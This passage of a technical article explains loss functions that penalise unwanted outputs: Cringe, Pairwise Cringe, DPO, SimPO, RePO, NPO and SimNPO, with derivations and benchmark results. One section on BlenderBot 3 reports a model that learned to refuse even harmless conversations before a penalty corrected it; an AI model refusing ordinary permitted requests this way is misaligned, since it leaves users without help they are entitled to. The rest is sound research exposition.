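| funny | 0 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| purple | −2 | 0.43% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The nonsensical "purple" gains a little probability in both cases. The Cringe step doesn't change its logit, but when the pair's combined probability falls, the probability of every other token rises by the same factor. A real training step changes the network's weights, which affect all the logits, so the other logits will also change somewhat.

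The Cringe loss and unlikelihood training are more alike than a single step suggests. The next time the Cringe loss is applied at the same position, it might sample "kind" or "funny" instead of "right". Averaged over the possible samples, 62% of its upward push goes to "right", 27% to "kind" and 11% to "funny". Unlikelihood training divides its push in almost the same way, with 66%, 24% and 9%, and gives the last 1% to "purple". The difference is that the Cringe loss excludes tokens outside the top k, which can together hold a good deal of probability in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

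Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, the Cringe loss can strongly penalise an unwanted token that has a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the unwanted token's logit is p_neg/(p_neg + p_pos), where p_neg and p_pos are the probabilities of the unwanted token and the alternative token, so it depends only on their ratio. Suppose the model gives each of a hundred continuations a probability of about 1%, as can happen in open conversation. If one of them is unwanted, the gradient on its logit is about 0.01 under the unlikelihood penalty and about 0.5 under the Cringe loss.

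### Training on the model's own replies

The method is called "iterative" because it repeats training with this loss. Adolphs and colleagues first trained the model on the labelled examples until it stopped improving. The model then wrote new replies to the training prompts, and a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labelled each reply, much as PPO uses a reward model. They added these replies to the data and trained again. In principle, people could do the labelling instead. Their experiments ran for at most two rounds.

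The second round lets the model learn from mistakes it still makes, which a fixed dataset may not contain. Each round is only partly on-policy, because the replies stay the same while the model changes. The loop also trains the model to imitate replies that the classifier labels as good, so any gain from iteration comes from both penalising bad replies and imitating good ones.

### Tests on toxic prompts and contradictions

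Adolphs and colleagues reused two tests from Arora and colleagues. Both tests used a 400-million-parameter version of Meta's BlenderBot chatbot that had already been trained on Reddit conversations. Such a model tends to answer insults with insults. In the safety test, the model replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. The contradiction test used dialogues from DECODE, a dataset in which people had labelled replies as contradictory or not, and another classifier judged the model's replies.

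A model could pass either test by giving the same bland answer to everything. To detect this, both tests also measured F1, the word overlap between the model's replies and human ones in small talk.

The baselines included the unlikelihood loss and Director, a method by Arora and colleagues that adds a second output layer to the network. The first layer produces next-token probabilities as usual. The second estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text would still be acceptable if that token came next. During generation, the model raises the second layer's estimates to an adjustable power, multiplies them by the first layer's probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to one. This adds little computing time but requires changing the model's architecture, whereas the Cringe loss changes only the training. In Arora and colleagues' human evaluation of replies to toxic prompts,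 107 of 150 replies from Director were safe, compared with 54 of 150 from the plain model.

The sigmoid-only baseline adapts an idea from machine translation. A sentence often has several good translations, but under softmax, raising the probability of one token takes probability from the others. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) therefore replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each token. Training can then push an unwanted token's score towards zero without automatically raising any other token's score. Adolphs and colleagues also included a reranker, which generates several replies and keeps the one that a classifier scores highest.

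| Method | Safe replies | F1, safety models | Non-contradictory replies | F1, contradiction models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Sigmoid-only | 94.7% | 16.5 | 93.8% | 18.9 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| Cringe, with iteration | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

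Only Cringe had a second round, so the losses are most fairly compared after the first. On safety, Cringe then beat unlikelihood by about eight percentage points but was level with Director and the sigmoid-only model. Its rise to 99.9% came from the second round, which might have improved the other methods too. On contradictions, Cringe was slightly ahead after one round, and the second added another point.

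Another problem with the safety figure is that the same classifier labelled the model's replies for the second round and scored the test, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier rates as safe. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the safety test with the Perspective API, a separate tool that scores text for toxicity. By this measure, 77.2% of the baseline's replies were safe, compared with 93.8% for unlikelihood, 97.5% for Cringe after one round and 99.9% after iteration. The improvement is not just an artefact of the first classifier. However, iterated Cringe no longer had the lead, because Director scored 100.0%, and Cringe's one-round advantage over unlikelihood shrank to about four points.

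### Tests on open conversation

The third experiment used more varied feedback from the FITS dataset, which contains about 22,000 conversations in which people talked to chatbots on diverse topics and labelled each reply as good or bad. Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine, and used F1 to measure its word overlap with human-written answers. F1 rose from 14.9 to 17.5 with unlikelihood training and to 17.8 with Cringe.

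The gap of 0.3 is small, and a second round of training did not widen it. That round raised F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on familiar topics but lowered it from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics absent from the training data. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is consistent with the rise in perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8 in the same round, above the untrained model's 10.0. Most of the benefit here came from training on labelled feedback, and the choice between the two losses made little difference.

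Larger experiments followed with BlenderBot 3, which Meta had opened to the public in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a classifier on ratings from crowdworkers and users, used it to label the chatbot's past replies, and applied the Cringe loss to the bad ones. For the full model, with 175 billion parameters, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of replies as good before this training and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds. Repeating the process may not explain all of the increase, because the group also improved the labelling for the second round by adding rules to catch repeated phrases and poor punctuation, and by discarding labels the classifier was unsure about.

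An experiment on a 3-billion-parameter version separates the effect of the penalty from that of imitation. Training only on replies that the classifier labelled good raised the share of new replies labelled good from 83.3% to 90.3%. Adding the replies labelled bad, with the Cringe loss, raised this share only to 90.4%, but it raised F1, which measures overlap with expert-written answers, from 16.64 to 17.48. In the first round, imitation therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain measured by the classifier, and the penalty's contribution shows up only in F1.

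### A less favourable test by another group

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) obtained much weaker results with the Cringe loss in *Click*. They trained a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot model on conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive replies, then sampled 25 replies to each test prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic was 45.0% after ordinary training on the non-toxic replies, 45.3% with unlikelihood and 43.7% with Cringe. Director reduced it to 16.4%, although its replies became less varied. Their own method, Click, reduced it to 8.4% by comparing the likelihoods of whole good and bad replies that the model had written itself.

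Cringe also produced the least fluent replies of the seven methods. Their perplexity under a larger model was 9.1, compared with 6.3 for unlikelihood and 5.2 for ordinary training.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two sets of results. Zheng and colleagues tried weights α of only 0.1 to 0.3, lower than any in the original experiments, and they appear to have run a single round. Their test is also stricter, because a single toxic reply among 25 counts as a failure. Adolphs and colleagues generated replies with beam search, while Zheng and colleagues sampled at random. Beam search may avoid an unwanted token once it ranks below the alternatives, but random sampling will still sometimes pick it. The Cringe loss pushes the token down only weakly after that point, so it may suit beam search better.

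### When the model has no good alternative

Adolphs and colleagues note that the model must already be good enough to offer sensible alternatives, because the method draws the alternative token from the model's own top predictions. If all five candidates after "You are so" are insults, training lowers the probability of one insult and raises that of another. They tested only two model sizes and left open how much the model's quality matters.

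In the BlenderBot 3 experiments, Xu, Ju and colleagues further trained the 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the classifier's labels, using unsafe replies as negative examples. The share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%, about the same as the original model's 64.2%. F1 fell from 17.48 to 12.27, and the model often produced incoherent text. According to the group, the loss had taught the model what not to say on sensitive subjects, but the data contained too few examples of what to say instead.

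They then supplied the missing examples by training the model to replace each unsafe reply with a polite refusal that mentioned the topic and suggested talking about something else. Over 99% of replies were now safe even in the most hostile conversations, but the model also refused in harmless ones, and F1 was only 15.59. To correct this, they used the Cringe loss to penalise refusals in harmless conversations. F1 recovered to 17.18, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe. The penalty worked well here, presumably because the model already had plenty of ordinary replies to use instead of a refusal.

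Adolphs and colleagues also warn that removing one fault can make the model worse at other things. In the contradiction experiment, the second round made replies to the validation prompts more consistent but lowered F1 in small talk. Using a smaller α or fewer rounds limits this damage but leaves more of the original fault.

Label quality is another limit, since some users deliberately give false feedback. When Xu, Ju and colleagues trained the smaller BlenderBot 3 directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, F1 fell from 16.52 to 15.22. It rose to 16.78 when they first trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to label all the replies.

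## Pairwise Cringe: switching the penalty by the likelihood margin

When a developer turns preference pairs into binary labels, the Cringe loss penalises every dispreferred response, including sound ones such as the textbook definition of inflation. Training keeps lowering the logit of each token in the definition until the model's own alternatives to that token rank well above it, even if the model already assigns the preferred answer a much higher probability than the definition.

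A preference pair is only a reason to make one answer more likely than the other. Once the model has learned that order, further training on the pair mostly makes a sound definition harder to produce. Xu and colleagues therefore added a gate to the Cringe loss in December 2023 and called the result the Pairwise Cringe loss. The gate reduces training on a pair as the preferred response's likelihood margin over the other grows, so more of the training goes to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

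### The margin, the gate and the loss

The calculation starts with the likelihood margin M, the log-probability of y_w minus that of y_l. A sigmoid turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ((b − M)/τ)

The gate is close to 1 when M is far below the threshold b, exactly 0.5 when M equals b, and close to 0 when M is far above it. The constant τ sets how gradual the change is. The gate then multiplies the loss that binary Cringe training would use for the same two responses:

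L_pair = g · B, where B = −log π_θ(y_w|x) + α · L_Cringe(y_l)

B consists of the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response and the Cringe loss on the dispreferred one, with weight α.

For the main AlpacaFarm model, Xu and colleagues set b to −10 in both training rounds. They set τ to 10 in the first round and 1 in the second, which added new responses from the model itself. The table shows the gate at these settings.

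| Margin M | Gate with τ = 10 | Gate with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −12 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −8 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| +30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The gate closes gradually over a wide range of margins when τ = 10, but is nearly a step function at a margin of −10 when τ = 1.

At the threshold margin of −10, the dispreferred response is still e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the preferred one. For two responses of 100 tokens, this is an average difference of only 0.1 in log-probability per token, but training on the pair still weakens before the model ranks them correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes a similar criticism of DPO, that if the reference model favours the dispreferred response, the policy can reach a low loss while still favouring it.

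The exact threshold, b, made little difference to Pairwise Cringe. Setting it to 0 instead of −10 in the first round lowered performance on AlpacaFarm by about one percentage point. This is less surprising because the gate is wide. With τ = 10, the change only raises the gate's value at M = 0 from 0.27 to 0.5.

Because the gate multiplies all of B, a small gate value weakens training on the preferred response as well as the penalty. This is a drawback when the preferred response is itself unlikely. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses have log-probabilities of −200 and −240. The margin is 40, so with b = −10 and τ = 10 the gate is 0.007, and the model learns almost nothing from a good answer that it would rarely write. Supervised fine-tuning would train on that answer at full strength.

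The loss uses no reference model, so training needs only the policy's own log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues left out the KL penalty that PPO and DPO build on because they saw no deterioration without it, though they say it might help in other settings. Runs lasted at most 1,000 updates and typically took under three hours on up to sixteen A100 processors. A developer with both preference pairs and individually labelled responses can use the pairwise loss for the former and the binary loss for the latter in the same training run.

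### How the gate changes the gradient

The gate depends on the model's own probabilities, so it has a gradient of its own. The product rule gives

∇L_pair = g∇B + B∇g

The derivative of the sigmoid σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and here z = (b − M)/τ, so

∇g = −g(1 − g)/τ · ∇M

Substituting this gives the full gradient:

∇L_pair = g∇B − B · g(1 − g)/τ · ∇M

The term g∇B is the gradient of binary Cringe training, scaled by the gate. The other term, called the margin push here, comes from differentiating the gate. Since B is positive and gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term always pushes the margin up by making y_w more likely and y_l less likely.

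Xu and colleagues describe the loss as a combination of methods that work with the probabilities of whole responses, such as DPO and PPO, and methods that work with individual tokens, such as Cringe and unlikelihood training. A calculation with their settings suggests that the combination is very uneven.

If two 100-token responses each have a log-probability of −100, the margin is 0, the gate is 0.27 and B is about 100. The scaled loss raises log π_θ(y_w|x) with a strength of 0.27. The margin push adds 100 × 0.27 × 0.73/10, or about 2, to that strength, and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) with a strength of about 2.

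Suppose a token in the dispreferred response and the alternative token sampled by the Cringe loss each have probability p = 0.4. Lowering a token's log-probability pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − p, so the margin push contributes about 1.2. The Cringe loss contributes 0.27 × α × 0.5, which is only 0.0013 because α was 0.01. In this example the margin push is nearly 900 times as strong.

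The small α accounts for much of this imbalance. Adolphs and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 for the original Cringe loss, whereas Xu and colleagues found that 0.005 to 0.01 worked best for both the binary and pairwise versions. At these weights, most of the downward pressure on a dispreferred response comes from the gate, except when the model gives that response a much higher likelihood than the preferred one. In that case, g is close to 1 and 1 − g is close to 0, so the margin push vanishes and the loss behaves like binary Cringe.

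The margin push on y_l also has the same form as gradient ascent, which pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable. The gate weakens this push as the margin grows, because g(1 − g) shrinks towards zero. But the gate depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If log π_θ(y_w|x) falls from −100 to −110 while log π_θ(y_l|x) falls from −100 to −140, the loss drops from about 27 to 2, although the preferred response has become less likely. The likelihood term in B discourages such a change but does not rule it out.

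Xu and colleagues also tried a hard gate, which is 1 when M is at or below b and 0 otherwise. A step function is flat on both sides of the step, so its gradient is zero and the gate no longer pushes on the margin. On AlpacaFarm, the hard gate scored four to five percentage points below the soft gate in each round. Xu and colleagues suspect the missing gradient is the reason.

The calculation above supports them. Without the margin push, the hard-gated model trains on the preferred answers in pairs it ranks in the wrong order, and the only penalty left is a Cringe term with a weight of 0.01 or less. This is close to supervised fine-tuning on a subset of the data. The soft gate's lead therefore probably comes more from the margin push than from stopping training on a pair gradually instead of suddenly.

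### Summed margins and response length

M depends on the lengths of the two responses because longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. Suppose b = −10 and τ = 10, and the responses have 50 and 80 tokens, both with an average log-probability of −1 per token. If annotators preferred the longer response, M is −30 and the gate is 0.88. If they preferred the shorter one, M is +30 and the gate is 0.02. The difference in length alone makes the gate about 49 times as large in the first case.

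The gate therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the better answer is also longer, and little weight to pairs that could teach the model to be brief. AlpacaFarm's win rate does not correct for length, so an improvement on that benchmark could partly reflect longer answers.

Length also affects how quickly the gate closes. To move a pair's margin from −30 to +30, the average per-token difference between the two responses must change by 1 if both have 60 tokens, but by only 0.2 if both have 300. In the paper's formula, B is a sum over tokens too, so a long preferred answer increases the margin push on its pair.

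The code printed in Xu and colleagues' appendix differs from the formula here. It divides the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens, so the margin becomes a difference between two averages, and its scale shrinks by a factor of a hundred or more for typical answers.

SimPO, a 2024 relative of DPO, deliberately uses averaged margins, so it gives a sense of the right scale for τ. It weights each pair by σ(β(γ − M̄)), where M̄ is the average log-probability per token of y_w minus that of y_l. This has the same form as the Pairwise Cringe gate, with γ in place of b and 1/β in place of τ. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran SimPO with β = 10 and γ between 0.3 and 0.4, which corresponds to a τ of 0.1. The τ of 10 that Xu and colleagues used in the first round would make the gate a hundred times as wide.

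With averaged margins between −1 and +1, the first-round gate would vary only from 0.29 to 0.25, making it a nearly constant multiplier. Such a multiplier has little effect under Adam, the usual optimiser, because, as Wu and colleagues note, Adam adjusts for the overall scale of the gradients. In the second round, with τ = 1, the gate would still vary about sevenfold, but between 0.00012 and 0.00002, so every pair would be almost switched off.

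This is a calculation from the printed code, and the actual experiments probably used sums. The best evidence is the hard gate, which had a threshold of −10 in the first round. With averaged margins, a pair would pass that gate only if the preferred response were about 22,000 times less likely per token than the dispreferred one, which should almost never happen. Training would then have left the model unchanged, but its win rate on AlpacaFarm rose from the SFT model's 36.7% to 47.8%.

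The original training code would show how the margin is computed, but it is hard to find. ParlAI, Meta's dialogue toolkit, includes the binary Cringe loss, but it was archived in November 2023, a month before the pairwise paper appeared. The README of a later Meta repository for research on reasoning, alignment and memory mentions the paper, according to a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, but only in a block that the page does not display. Anyone reimplementing the loss should therefore check how the margin is computed before copying b and τ from the paper, because both values need to be far smaller if the margin is an average.

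### A test on repetition

Xu and colleagues first tried the loss on repetition, because a program can count repeats exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on a large collection of web text to predict the next sentence. For each prompt, the model then wrote one continuation with greedy decoding and another with beam blocking, which prevented repeats. If the greedy continuation repeated any sequence of three tokens from itself or the prompt, it became the dispreferred response and the beam-blocked one the preferred. This gave 49,285 pairs.

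The trained models generated continuations of new prompts with greedy decoding. The table gives the average number of repeated three-token sequences per response and the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the human continuation. The Cringe figures are from the first of two rounds of training.

| Text | Repeats per response | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before preference training | 15.21 | 11.65 |
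| Binary Cringe, first round | 1.18 | 11.25 |
| Pairwise Cringe, first round | 1.39 | 12.36 |
| Human continuations | 0.892 | – |

After one round, binary Cringe had reduced repetition slightly more than Pairwise Cringe, but its F1 had fallen below the original model's. In the final comparison, DPO and Pairwise Cringe both came close to the human rate of repetition, and binary Cringe was slightly further from it. Xu and colleagues report that Pairwise Cringe also had the highest F1, slightly above DPO's and well above binary Cringe's, which was still no better than the original model's.

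Every method reduced repetition by more than 90%, so the gate made little difference there, but it did improve the quality of the remaining text. This fits its purpose, since binary Cringe keeps penalising the ordinary words in a repetitive continuation after the model has learned to prefer the other continuation. F1 is a crude measure of quality, though, because a good continuation can share few words with the one a person wrote.

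Binary labels are less reliable for AlpacaFarm's general instructions, and there the gated loss beat binary Cringe by six percentage points after one round.

### Earlier margin losses and the case for a hard cutoff

Researchers trained models to keep a margin between preferred and dispreferred items long before they applied the idea to language models. Xu and colleagues trace it to work on support vector machines in the late 1990s. These classifiers commonly use a hinge loss, which decreases linearly as the margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches a target.

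*SLiC-HF* (2023) applied a hinge loss to preference pairs for language models:

L = max(0, δ − M) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x)

The hinge raises the margin until it reaches the target δ. The other term, weighted by λ, is ordinary next-token training on a target text y_ref, which keeps the model close to the SFT model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that δ can be constant or depend on how far apart the two responses are in score or rank. Two other hard-margin methods from 2023 are RRHF and Click; Zheng and colleagues used Click to reduce toxic replies.

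A hinge loss also has a hard cutoff, but it differs from the hard gate that Xu and colleagues tested. Below the target, the gradient of the hinge is −∇M, so training increases the margin directly and at full strength. The hard gate in Pairwise Cringe never optimises the margin directly, so its weak results don't show how a hinge loss will perform. Above the cutoff, SLiC-HF continues its likelihood training on y_ref, while Pairwise Cringe stops training on the pair.

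Xu and colleagues cited some evidence that hard-margin methods do worse than DPO, and SLiC-HF often does. But Wu and colleagues later obtained good results with a simpler hinge loss, RePO:

L_RePO = max(0, γ − M̄)

RePO uses SimPO's averaged margin and has no term for y_ref. As β increases, SimPO's weighting approaches RePO's sudden cutoff, so the two differ mainly in how sharply training on a pair stops. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The two Llama columns use different preference data, and a better reward model ranked the responses in the newer set.

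| Method | Cutoff | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, newer data | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Hard | 24.1% | 26.9% | 33.9% | 65.1% |
| DPO | Soft | 20.3% | 40.2% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | Soft | 30.2% | 43.8% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | Hard | 30.4% | 46.7% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

RePO beat SimPO by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. Changes in answer length can easily produce differences this small, even with the correction, so the safest reading is that a hard cutoff did no harm. The gap between RePO and SLiC-HF, which both use a hard cutoff, is much larger, at 6 to 24 points, so the sharpness of the cutoff made less difference than the rest of the loss. RePO differs from SLiC-HF in averaging the margin and dropping the extra likelihood term, and the experiment does not show which of these changes mattered more.

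Wu and colleagues also replaced DPO's smooth loss with a hinge on the same margin. This raised the win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% for Llama 3 with the newer data, and from 70.4% to 73.8% for Gemma 2. A hybrid that stops suddenly at the cutoff but gives more weight to pairs further below it scored 50.8% and 71.8%, so neither shape was better on both models. Developers can run a similar comparison without writing a new loss, since Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a hinge loss as an option for DPO training. In that option, β is the reciprocal of the target margin, so β = 0.1 means a target of 10.

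The cutoff, γ, mattered a good deal in RePO. As γ was raised, the win rate improved and then fell, as the model went on separating pairs that it already ranked correctly. With γ at 0.4, 48% of the pairs were past the cutoff and had no effect on the model by step 200 of 467, and 58% by step 400. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. Wu and colleagues think that the model benefits from strong updates early, while it is still learning to tell the responses apart, and that a stricter cutoff later protects it from overfitting.

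## Gates that use a reference model: DPO, NPO and KTO

The gates in Pairwise Cringe, SimPO and RePO depend only on the likelihoods of the model in training. DPO has a gate too, but it only becomes visible in the gradient. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β(M − M_ref)), where M_ref is the reference model's likelihood margin for the same two responses. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the chain rule gives

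∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−β(M − M_ref)) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent therefore pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up and log π_θ(y_l|x) down with equal strength, which the sigmoid controls. The sigmoid is 0.5 when training starts and falls towards 0 as the margin rises above the reference model's. If training on other pairs lowers the margin instead, the sigmoid rises towards 1. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor. (An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid, which would give the most weight to pairs the model has already learned.)

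The sigmoid equals σ((M_ref − M)/(1/β)), which is the Pairwise Cringe gate, σ((b − M)/τ), with τ = 1/β and a separate threshold b = M_ref for each pair. The usual β of 0.1 gives τ = 10, the value Xu and colleagues used in their first round.

Pairwise Cringe multiplies the loss by its gate g, which makes the push on the margin proportional to g(1 − g). This push approaches zero for pairs that the model ranks very wrongly. DPO's gate instead multiplies the push on the margin directly, so the push is strongest when the model's margin is far below the reference model's.

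### A fixed threshold or the reference model's margin

Suppose the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred response, with M_ref = −30, and training with β = 0.1 has raised M to −10. The model still strongly favours that response, but DPO's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to σ(−2), or 0.12. A fixed gate with b = 0 and τ = 10 gives a weight of σ(1), or 0.73. When the two responses become equally likely, DPO's weight is 0.05 and the fixed gate's is 0.5. The difference is sharper with a larger β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which would make DPO's weight only 0.00005 at M = −10.

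The fixed threshold keeps the gate large until the model ranks the pair correctly. But a response can have a low likelihood for harmless reasons, such as its length or an unusual name. In the earlier example of 50- and 80-token responses, length alone made the Pairwise Cringe gate 49 times as large when annotators preferred the longer response as when they preferred the shorter one. DPO's gate starts at 0.5 in both cases, because length affects M and M_ref equally.

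DPO also protects pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. If M_ref is +30 and M falls to +10 during training on other pairs, DPO's weight rises to 0.88, compared with 0.27 for the fixed gate. However, DPO also gives more weight to pairs that need little training. Its weight on this pair starts at 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the fixed gate.

When annotators disagree, the reference model can even decide the final order. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, considered a prompt with two responses, where a share s of the labels favours the first and the rest favour the second. The average DPO loss is smallest when σ(β(M − M_ref)) = s, which means

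M = M_ref + (1/β) · log(s/(1 − s))

With β = 0.1 and 60% agreement, the labels raise the margin by only 4.1. If the reference model finds the minority's choice more than 58 times as likely, the best DPO policy will still give that choice a higher probability. With M_ref = −30, it takes more than 95% agreement to reverse the order. This follows from the RLHF objective, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is sensible when the reference model is good and the labels are noisy, but it preserves the reference model's mistakes when the labels are right.

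### The "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues credit DPO's gate with keeping the model from degenerating, citing as evidence a baseline without it. The baseline raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), with the second term optionally multiplied by a constant α between 0 and 1. When α = 1, the loss is −M, and its gradient is the DPO gradient with the gate held constant.

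DPO was first tested on sentiment. GPT-2 large received the opening words of a film review and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score. The baseline was trained with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and each model's score and KL divergence from the reference model were measured every 100 steps. DPO scored highest at every level of divergence, ahead of the baseline and PPO.

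On harder tasks, Rafailov and colleagues found most of the baseline's responses meaningless. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated the word "when" for the rest of the answer. Its summary of a post about an accident at a funeral began with a few relevant words before falling into the same loop. They attribute these failures to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and they left the baseline out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons, so it has no win rates there.

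The DPO paper calls its baseline "unlikelihood" and cites Welleck and colleagues, whose penalty, −log(1 − p), shrinks towards zero as a token becomes unlikely. The baseline instead minimises log p, which keeps pushing the probability down however low it already is. Its meaningless summaries are therefore evidence against gradient ascent without a gate or a bound, but the paper did not test the original unlikelihood loss.

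### NPO: penalising bad examples alone

Gradient ascent is also a common starting point in machine unlearning, where the training data may consist only of text that the model should forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO to this case by dropping the preferred response. Let r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a bad response y, so that log r is its log-ratio. The NPO loss is

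L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

To find the gradient, write r^β as exp(β log r) and differentiate with respect to log r. The β that comes down cancels the one in 2/β, leaving 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of log r is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), and

∇L_NPO = [2r^β/(1 + r^β)] · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

Plain gradient ascent has the same gradient without the factor in brackets. At the start, r = 1 and the factor is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same first step. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of −20 gives r^β = 0.135 and a factor of 0.24. At a log-ratio of −50, the factor is 0.01. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

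The fading weight slows the model's drift considerably. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple logistic classifier whose examples barely overlap. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. By a rough calculation, if each NPO step lowers the log-ratio in proportion to the fading weight, doubling the number of steps eventually adds only about 7 units to the total fall when β = 0.1, while under gradient ascent it doubles the total fall.

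Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They first fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B chat model on all the pairs, then trained it to forget some of the authors. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares this model with one retrained without those authors, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. "Model utility" measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world.

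When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer would have had to stop training at the right step, which varied from run to run with no clear pattern. For 5% and 10% of the authors, gradient ascent never reached a forget quality of 0.05. NPO reached it for 5%, and its forget quality then stayed level. For 10%, NPO also needed a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the data that the model should remember. With a larger weight on the retain loss, this combination forgot 90% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

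Unexpectedly, the retain loss also improved forget quality, which rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the loss's weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. A retrained model likewise gives fluent but wrong answers about authors it has never seen.

### SimNPO: removing the reference model again

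NPO's weight is about 1 for every example at first, so its early training resembles gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, blame this for a loss of utility in the first passes through the data. They also object that the weight depends on how far an example has moved, and not on how likely it still is. Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

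L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is an optional margin, usually zero. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the weight on ∇log π_θ(y|x) is 2q/((1 + q)|y|), where q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A memorised answer with q = 0.9 has a weight of 0.95/|y|, and an answer of the same length with q = 0.05 has a weight of 0.10/|y|. NPO would give both answers an initial weight of 1.

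Like the unlikelihood penalty, SimNPO's penalty therefore fades when the unwanted text is improbable in absolute terms. Averaging over tokens makes this workable for whole responses. On a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, SimNPO's weight is about 0.0095, while the whole-response unlikelihood penalty has almost no effect.

The table gives results from Fan and colleagues for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. NPO and SimNPO both include a retain loss.

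| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The retain loss alone preserved most of the utility, but the model resembled the retrained one only once the penalty had a gate. The gap between 0.79 and 0.99 is weaker evidence, because both are p-values far above 0.05, so the test detected no difference in either case. Fan and colleagues report that NPO's forget quality was close to zero on the answers the model had memorised most strongly, which is a better argument for SimNPO. SimNPO also retained more knowledge on MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget news articles or books. In the book test, the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from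 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO and to 48.3 with SimNPO.

Neither gate stops unlearning from damaging knowledge the model should retain. On questions about authors it was not meant to forget, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with NPO and to 0.54 with SimNPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a steep loss of utility with SimNPO even with a retain loss, and attributes it to the lack of a reference model, because nothing in the penalty limits how far the policy moves. SimNPO is still a standard baseline, for example in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026).

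### Adding these penalties to DPO

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) compared three of these penalties in preference training. It kept the DPO loss and added a penalty on a third response, which the reference model generates with greedy decoding. A hard gate turns this penalty on only when M is below zero, and the penalty's weight is proportional to the size of the error. In the example with M_ref = −30 and M = −10, the extra penalty would still be active even though DPO's weight had fallen to 0.12.

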